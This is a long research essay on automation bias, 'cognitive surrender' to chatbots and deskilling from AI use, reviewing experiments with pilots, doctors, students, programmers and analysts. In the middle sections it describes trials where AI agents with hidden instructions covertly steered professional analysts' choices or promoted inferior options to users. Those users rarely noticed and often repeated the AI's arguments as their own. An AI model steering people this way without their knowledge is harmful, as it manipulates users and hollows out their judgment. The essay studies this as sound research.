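Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how engineers in industrial plants install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. It cites research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. If the system also decides faster than a person and uses more information, the operator can't check how it reached a decision and can judge only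 whether the result looks acceptable. A hiring manager who has just had a chatbot rank forty applications is in much the same position.

Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely because it is usually right. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in 1993. In a simple flight simulation on a computer, volunteers steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. An automatic system handled most gauge faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept rising and falling. Volunteers who had nothing to do except watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults, so the faults weren't hard to see.

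Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students on another simulated flight. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students took that action about 65% of the time.

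*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of this research by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes both complacency and automation bias to lapses of attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, because the automated task is the obvious one to neglect. A similar lapse can produce automation bias when people look at a gauge that contradicts the machine but don't take in what it shows.

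It can be sensible not to check a reliable system. Suppose our hiring manager takes three minutes to check a chatbot's summary of an application, and she loses an hour later for each mistake she misses. If one summary in ten is wrong, a check saves her six minutes on average, so she checks them all. If a better model gets only one in fifty wrong, a check saves her 72 seconds on average, so she stops checking. With the old model, 100 summaries contained ten mistakes, and if she caught nine, she missed one. With the better model, 100 summaries contain only two mistakes, but she misses both.

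She is still better off, because she saves five hours of checking and loses only one extra hour to trouble. But this calculation counts only her own time. It leaves out the harm to the candidate whose summary was wrong, which the manager has little reason to include. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a reliable system's rare mistakes may be the serious ones. Slides from an online academy run by NASA describe a general pattern in which a machine that does more of a job helps more when it works and causes more trouble when it fails.

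The slides propose transparency as a remedy, so that people can keep track of the situation. Another remedy is to hand the task back to the operator occasionally, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists among the established ways to prevent complacency. For example, an employer could have the manager judge every tenth application without the chatbot.

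### Why expertise is weak protection

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts and novices alike, and neither simple practice nor training got rid of them. This makes sense if the cause is attention. Expertise helps people judge what they are looking at, but it doesn't give them more time to look, and a long run of good results gives experts the same reason to relax as it gives anyone else.

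An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes two studies. In one, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer program that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. They may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Six people are too few to say much about skilled readers in general. In the other study, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

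However, expertise may sometimes help people check an AI's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and examine what the agent had done. The sample is too small to show how much expertise helps.

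A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), can't settle the matter. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and used a model to rate each user's expertise at the task. When a session ran into trouble, experts recovered and achieved a verified success 15% of the time, and novices 4%. But the rating depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify and how often they corrected it, so people who checked more would look more expert, whatever they knew. Claude also wrote about 3,200 words for each instruction from an expert and 600 for each one from a novice, so experts had far more to check.

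### Cognitive surrender

The older experiments used gauges and alarms, whereas a chatbot answers almost any question in fluent prose. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people scrutinise such answers. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" that operates outside the brain. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation.

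Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that quickly comes to mind is tempting but wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), one group in the first experiment worked alone and another could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and a confident wrong one the other half.

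gentic.news' *Wharton Study* gives the main figures:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who consulted it and followed its answer | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Share of puzzles solved with access to it | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Share solved by people working alone | 45.8% | 45.8% |

People followed the chatbot's right answers only 13 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. If they had checked every answer successfully, the gap would have been 100 percentage points. The small gap counts against the claim that people rely on AI because it is accurate. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 points, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

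However, the 79.8% probably overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and some of those who followed a wrong answer would have given the same one without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because the puzzles the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random. That average seems to include puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. Of the people who consulted it and received a wrong answer from it, at most about one in five can have solved the puzzle.

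The same figures support the defenders. People using a chatbot that was right half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than they solved alone. On these numbers, a chatbot would have to be wrong almost two thirds of the time before access to it did more harm than good. Current chatbots are right about such puzzles far more often than that. The participants had no warning that this one was unusual, so they may have been applying a reasonable habit from ordinary life. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave themselves call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational".

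That article also reports that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, consulted the chatbot less and overruled its mistakes more often. People who already saw AI as authoritative were much more likely to follow a wrong answer.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes two further experiments. One gave half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The other paid half of its 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Both changes affected how well people did, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. If people surrender mainly to save effort, paying them to be right should help. Because the bonus always came with feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

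### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A puzzle about a bat and a ball has a right answer, which anyone who doubts the chatbot can work out. But many of the most important decisions have several defensible answers. Following an AI on these isn't a mistake, so counting mistakes can't show whether people still decide for themselves.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026. They recruited 50 professional analysts who specialise in causal inference, which means estimating the effect of something without a controlled experiment. Each analyst received data from Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board was deciding whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it, and needed to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts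 worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

The task involved five decisions, which the data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare how much they changed over time |
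| Which farms to assess | The full membership, or only enrolled farms |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service, or offer it to every farm |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent had to favour. Its hidden instructions also told it to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent was instructed to favour either option. If they were deciding for themselves, the coin flips should not have affected their choices.

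On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. So they chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to be contrary, the agent's lean determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and they agreed with it half the time by chance.

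The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. The agent's lean on that decision moved it by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 35 points.

But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisory service raises a farm's yield per hectare by 5% and its operating costs by 3%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a gain of 5%, which is enough for the board, but one who measures yield per unit of cost finds a gain of about 2%, which isn't. Both calculations are correct, so whoever chooses the measure largely determines the recommendation.

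Something like this seems to have happened. The agent's leans on the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, with only about three analysts for each. The 82% is therefore rough, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by the weaker result for the recommendation.

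Ordinary usage data might miss this kind of influence. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. That suggests people still control what matters most, but the Greenfields analysts were making planning decisions too. If an analyst typed "let's use yield per hectare" after the agent had argued for it, the choice could still count as hers in the usage data.

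### How the agent got its way

The agent didn't deceive anyone. But according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account of the trial, it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of later estimates to stay close to the first number mentioned in a meeting.

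Forming an opinion first only partly protected analysts from deferring to the agent. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. These figures come from a minority of the decisions, because the agent usually gave its view first.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. None of them suspected that someone had set the agent's views. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

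The 15% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a person convinced by an argument in a textbook will usually repeat the argument when asked for a justification, without naming the textbook. But the figure does mean that a client who reads the analysts' explanations would have little idea how much the agent contributed.

The transparency that the NASA slides recommend would have only partly solved the problem here. The agent gave its reasons openly and honestly, but the analysts would also have needed to know that a coin flip determined which reasons they heard.

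### How far to trust the result

A 72-point effect is far too large to be a fluke, even with 50 people. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could in principle have influenced it. This matters little for such a large effect, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline ones. In one of these, the agent's lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support (p = 0.11).

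It is harder to say how far the result applies outside the experiment. The farms were fictional, and nobody would gain or lose money from the recommendation. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. An agronomist with a decade's experience of the cooperative might have challenged the agent about yield per hectare. However, differences in experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

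The researchers also told the agent to take sides, which ordinary users seldom do. An agent without such instructions might present both options more fairly, but it would still tend to favor one. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This consistency would matter more if many analysts used the same model. But it doesn't show that the agent would argue persistently for its choices, and the trial didn't measure how strongly people follow an agent that nobody has told to persuade them.

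The most important evidence in the agent's favour is 凤凰网's report that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90. People weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

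Of these two groups of analyses, the ones done with AI are the better choice. Like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, the analysts seem to have gained accuracy on questions that have right answers but lost much of their influence over the answers to questions that don't.

A company that judges AI by its error rate would see only the gain. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks for mistakes won't catch a choice that isn't a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues' test with planted errors wouldn't detect such a choice either. Turner has a stricter standard: before putting his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions.

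### Persuasion and going along

The trial counts analysts as following the agent's lean whether they weighed its reasons or accepted its choice to save time, so 86% isn't a rate of deference. Herdağdelen and colleagues say the analysts may have been persuaded or may have just gone along.

Some of the results hint at whether people were going along with the agent or were persuaded by it. Analysts who neither took a position nor asked about alternatives seem to have gone along. The confidence of those who always followed the agent suggests persuasion, although people can also be confident about a decision they hardly considered. Repeating the agent's arguments fits both explanations, since a person who went along and then had to justify the choice would use the reasons the agent had already given.

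The result is troubling even if everyone was persuaded, because the same analyst would often have found the opposite case convincing if the coin had landed the other way. She would have had reasons for either choice, but she would not have used her judgment to decide between the two sets of reasons.

Asking people for their views before and after they get advice helps to separate the two. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues did this in an experiment with 233 people, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. Some advisers were neutral, while others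 had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option.

The advisers with hidden instructions made participants' odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five to eight times as high. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. More than three quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

Participants are less likely to have just gone along with the AI here, because changing a rating saves no work. The result suggests that AI can alter what people privately prefer, even when a better option is available. But participants may have changed their ratings because they trusted the adviser, without weighing what it said. They were also rating imaginary purchases, and some might have looked more carefully before spending their own money.

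A researcher could test whether people weigh an agent's reasons by varying those reasons. One group of analysts would get only the agent's recommendation, another would get the recommendation with a good argument, and a third would get it with a bad argument. If all three groups followed the agent equally often, the analysts would be deferring to it without weighing the arguments. If only the good argument made analysts more likely to follow the agent, they would be using some judgment.

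The design of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* could help test whether people check AI advice on personal decisions. The study gave each participant three chatbots built from that person's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. The study measured which chatbot people would rather ask, but the same design could also measure which chatbot's advice they follow. Someone who follows a chatbot that reaches a decision she likes for reasons she rejects is probably not paying much attention to the reasons.

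A researcher could also give the Greenfields analysts data from a second cooperative a week later and have them work without the agent. Analysts who had been persuaded to measure yield per hectare should mostly do so again and be able to defend that choice if a colleague challenged it. Those who had gone along with the agent without being persuaded should split between the two measures, much as they would have if they had never used it.

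Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Testing the first suggestion would also help to show why people follow an agent's preference. The agent would argue both sides equally well and then state a preference, again chosen by a coin flip. If the analysts had been following the agent because they heard only one side, its preference should mostly stop affecting their choices. If they still chose the option it preferred 86% of the time, giving them better arguments wouldn't be enough to make the decision theirs.

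## Whether relying on AI weakens the skill to do without it

An analyst who follows an AI agent's suggestion today may still be able to do the analysis alone tomorrow. If so, she can go back to making her own decisions whenever she likes. The argument that small acts of deference add up to a loss of agency therefore depends on a further claim, that people get worse at judging for themselves the longer they leave the judging to AI.

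### What counts as losing a skill

Suppose the hiring manager's chatbot goes down for a day and she judges the candidates badly. She may have lost a skill she once had. She may never have learned it, if she has used a chatbot since her first week in the job. Or she may still have the skill but not be trying very hard, because the chatbot usually catches what she misses.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. It describes this as the easiest kind of damage to see, because earlier assessments show what the person could do, and in principle the simplest to put right, because the person can practise again. A manager who never learned to judge candidates, however, needs a teacher, and she may not find one if none of her colleagues learned either.

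To show that AI causes deskilling, researchers have to measure how well people do a task without AI, both before they start using it and later, and compare the change with that in similar people who didn't use it. Suppose managers working unaided pick the better candidate 70% of the time before they get a chatbot and 60% of the time two years later. If similar managers who never had a chatbot fell from 70% to 63% over the same period, perhaps because applicants had started polishing their applications with AI, then the first group's use of AI explains only three points of the ten-point drop.

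The study also has to last long enough for skills to fade, since people rarely forget in an hour what took them years to learn. To separate lost skill from lost effort, researchers could pay participants for correct answers on the unaided test. If a manager's judgment recovers with payment, the earlier decline came from reduced effort.

A group that doesn't use AI is hard to find. In pilots for an experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The next group got a firmer warning, and about a quarter still used it. Shen and Tamkin eventually switched to a different recruitment platform and watched screen recordings.

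### Polish endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse at working without AI after using it comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the centres introduced such software with the three months after, counting only colonoscopies that doctors performed without it.

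The 19 doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per thousand. The difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

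But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections to the study. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, although a fall would be expected if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the software was in use. Busier doctors might miss more with or without AI, and the study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of doctors at centres without the software.

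Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have been trying less hard without losing any skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 2,000 examinations. Lenharo (2026) writes in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for Nature, that the software was also available on only some days. She quotes Budzyń and colleagues' own suggestion that constant exposure makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI.

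In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" instead. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may turn their attention to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this does no harm provided hospitals keep up the skills needed when the software fails or misleads, and they recommend regular "AI-off" practice.

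Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses. In the same exchange of letters, they suggested that if regular use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it, other researchers' trials comparing doctors' work with and without AI will overstate how much the software helps.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

At least one other study, which the search for *Augmentation or erosion?* did not find, directly tests whether doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The table shows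 how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps less often and three found them more often, about what we would expect from chance.

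This result offers only limited reassurance. The experienced doctors did no better with the software on, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but by the last phase they had about 17 more months of practice, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial was also too small to exclude a moderate effect. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a drop from 28% to about 23%, which is most of the drop the Polish study found.

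The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors still used the software on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might wear off after doctors stop using the software. That would help a hospital that decided to give up its software, but a hospital whose software suddenly failed would be in the same position as the Polish centres.

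Beginners may even learn from computer-aided detection software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked early training with the software to better quality in trainees' later independent colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off one automatic system after another. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They could still scan the instruments and steer reasonably well by hand, although only two of them practised with all the automation off sometimes or more often.

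The pilots had much more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing with no significant errors. Three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing.

The researchers also secretly gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't visibly checked. Noticing that a machine is wrong seems to be a different skill from working out what is right, and these pilots were worse at the second.

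Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, even when they no longer do the work themselves. That would be good news for people who want to use AI without losing their skills, but the evidence is weak. Nobody tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so some may always have been poor navigators, and those whose minds wandered may always have been careless.

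Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, with no AI in it, for more than ten years. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Students who practised better and learned less

A large experiment in a Turkish high school is the clearest evidence on people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 maths students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025). In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

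The researchers gave some classes an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for the practice part. Other classes got a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints and not answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solutions and the mistakes that teachers expected students to make. A third group had only their notes and textbooks. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the effects from which these average scores follow:

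| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI if assigned | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well. The tutor result is consistent with anything from a loss of three points out of 100 to a gain of two, so it rules out harm as large as the chatbot's but doesn't show a benefit.

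The students' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and the answer it gave was right only about half the time. If its mistakes had misled them, they should have done worst on exam questions that matched the practice problems it got wrong. But its logical mistakes, which were much more common than the other kind, had no clear effect on scores for the matching questions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch and so missed the practice. A more accurate chatbot wouldn't fix this, and might make it worse by giving students less reason to try the problems themselves.

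The exam came in the same session and tested what these students had just been practising, so they had failed to pick up a skill rather than lost one. Yet those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned any less than the others, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't.

Newer field data suggest that such effects can last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. This study is better suited than the Turkish experiment to detecting lasting effects. But the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those who took it up may have been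 losing interest in school at the same time.

The same paper describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had briefly used AI for maths and reading gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it. Some of the apparent loss of skill may therefore be a loss of patience.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment involved 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. They had to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

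The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The biggest gap was in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant made an enormous difference to their scores:

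| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then left all the code to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
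| Had AI check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The AI had written the code both for the people who scored 86% and for those who scored 39%, so an employer who looked only at the finished code would have had trouble telling them apart.

But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. People who ask for explanations are probably keener to learn in the first place. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has a similar problem. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, but weaker solvers may have asked more often.

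People's performance with AI can be a misleading guide to their ability without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who did better with AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of about −0.3 among 97 participants. A manager who promoted people based on their AI-assisted work could therefore pick people who would struggle if the AI were unavailable.

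### Customer-service workers who kept what they learned

A Quarterly Journal of Economics study of 5,172 customer-support agents found the opposite of deskilling. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts this study with the Turkish experiment. The agents' employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least skilled fifth improved by 36%. New agents who had it from the start became as fast in two months as those without it did in eight to ten.

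When the software failed and the agents had to work without suggestions, those who had been using it still worked better than they would have if they had never used it. The benefit was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The second result is evidence against the view that deferring to AI must weaken a skill. These agents seem to have learned good replies by using them.

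The study has some of what a test of deskilling needs, because people used the AI for months and had to work without it during outages. But it covers one kind of work at one company, and nobody planned the outages as a test. Tsipursky considers the evidence from them less conclusive than a long randomised experiment would be. The people who learned most were also newcomers, who had the most to learn. The most skilled agents got no faster with the assistant, and their customers became slightly less satisfied.

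### Why the results differ

The difference between beginners and experts doesn't fully explain who gains from AI and who loses, since the Turkish students were beginners and the programmers were new to Trio. Tsipursky's tentative explanation is that the support agents had to work with the advice. They could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next customer, whereas a student who copies out a solution does none of this.

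Another difference is that a support agent can reuse a good answer. A sentence that calms one angry customer will probably calm the next, so an agent who copies it has acquired part of the skill. The answer to one combinatorics problem doesn't help a student with the next unless the student understands how to reach it. On this account, copying teaches people a job when the job consists largely of reusing good answers. The manager might learn from a chatbot how to word a kind rejection letter, but she wouldn't learn to judge candidates from its verdicts, even if she read a thousand of them.

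The effect on skill also depends on what people would have done without AI. The Turkish students would have practised problems their teachers had chosen to prepare them for the exam, while the support agents would have learned slowly on the job.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A company could do so by randomly assigning support agents to three versions of the assistant. One would send its suggestions automatically unless the agent objected, another would make agents edit each suggestion, and the third would show its suggestion only after agents had drafted their own reply. The company could then switch the assistant off for a day each month and compare how well the three groups worked without it, to see what each had learned.

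### Designs that protect a skill

The guided tutor shows that the same model can harm learning or leave it intact, depending on how it responds. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result for feedback that prompts people to think about how they are using AI. People who received the feedback asked the AI for fewer answers and afterwards did about as well unaided as people who had never had the AI. The paper notes that AI helpers that hold back answers have so far prevented losses in skill but haven't left people more skilled than if they had worked alone.

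So far, good design mostly prevents AI from weakening people's skills. That is useful if people also get more done while using the AI, but this evidence gives someone who wants to learn combinatorics little reason to prefer the AI tutor to a textbook.

Protective designs may also be hard to build and sell. The Turkish teachers had to write out solutions and common mistakes for every practice problem, which nobody can do for everything a hiring manager might ask. Users who don't notice that they are learning less won't demand a tool that makes them work harder. The programmers who had AI write everything also finished a task of about 20 minutes two to five minutes sooner than those who used it in ways that preserved learning. A manager with targets to meet would notice the time saved long before the lost skill.

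Calculators are the main precedent for relying on a tool without losing the underlying skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. They regard the claim that AI, unlike calculators, will weaken skills as a hypothesis with weak early support.

### The skills that matter for agency

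Losing most skills only slightly reduces people's control over their lives, so it wouldn't count as disempowering by Sharma and colleagues' standard. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided has lost a useful skill, but she and her patients can still decide what to do as long as the software works and somebody can tell when it doesn't. The abilities that matter for agency are probably those that let a person direct and correct an AI: spotting a wrong answer, framing a problem and weighing values.

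There is some evidence on how well people spot wrong answers. The programmers who used AI were worst at finding errors in code, and many of the pilots failed to deal with a faulty instrument. The programmers without AI seem to have learned to check by doing the work, which is a reason to doubt that people can safely hand over the routine work and keep the checking. No study here tested how well people notice an AI's mistakes before and after months of relying on it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes a way to test whether people who check answers with AI become better at checking without it.

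Researchers have paid even less attention to how people frame problems. In all these experiments, the researchers or teachers decided what the problem was. The students got exercises, the pilots got a route and the programmers got two tasks with instructions. Their scores don't measure whether they had become worse at deciding what the task should be, as the Greenfields analysts had to do when they chose what "productivity" meant. A researcher could test this by giving the manager a description of a struggling team and asking her to list what she would want to know before hiring anyone, then repeating the exercise with a different team after she had used a chatbot for a year.

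None of these studies measured whether people became worse at weighing values. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which maps the studies that tested people without AI, argues that researchers could close the gap with existing instruments. That is probably true of maths and programming, which exams can test. A question such as whether a town should cut down its forest has no answer key, but researchers could still test whether people can give their own reasons for a choice and whether they stand by it a month later.

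If quick feedback is what let the support agents learn from AI, people are least likely to learn from it when they use it for major personal decisions. An agent finds out within a minute whether a reply worked, but someone who lets a chatbot decide whether she should move abroad or stay near her parents may not know for years how she feels about the choice.

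## Whether the effects cancel out or compound across a population

Suppose 10,000 analysts each choose between two defensible methods, and each is equally likely to prefer either. If they choose independently, about half will use each method. Chance typically moves the split by only 50 analysts, or half a percentage point.

Now suppose they all use one AI model that leans towards the first method, and 86% of them choose that method, the same rate at which the Greenfields analysts followed their agent. About 8,600 analysts would use the first method. If the model had leaned the other way, about 8,600 would have used the second. The model's default would determine which method the profession treats as normal, even though every analyst made the final choice and nobody made a mistake.

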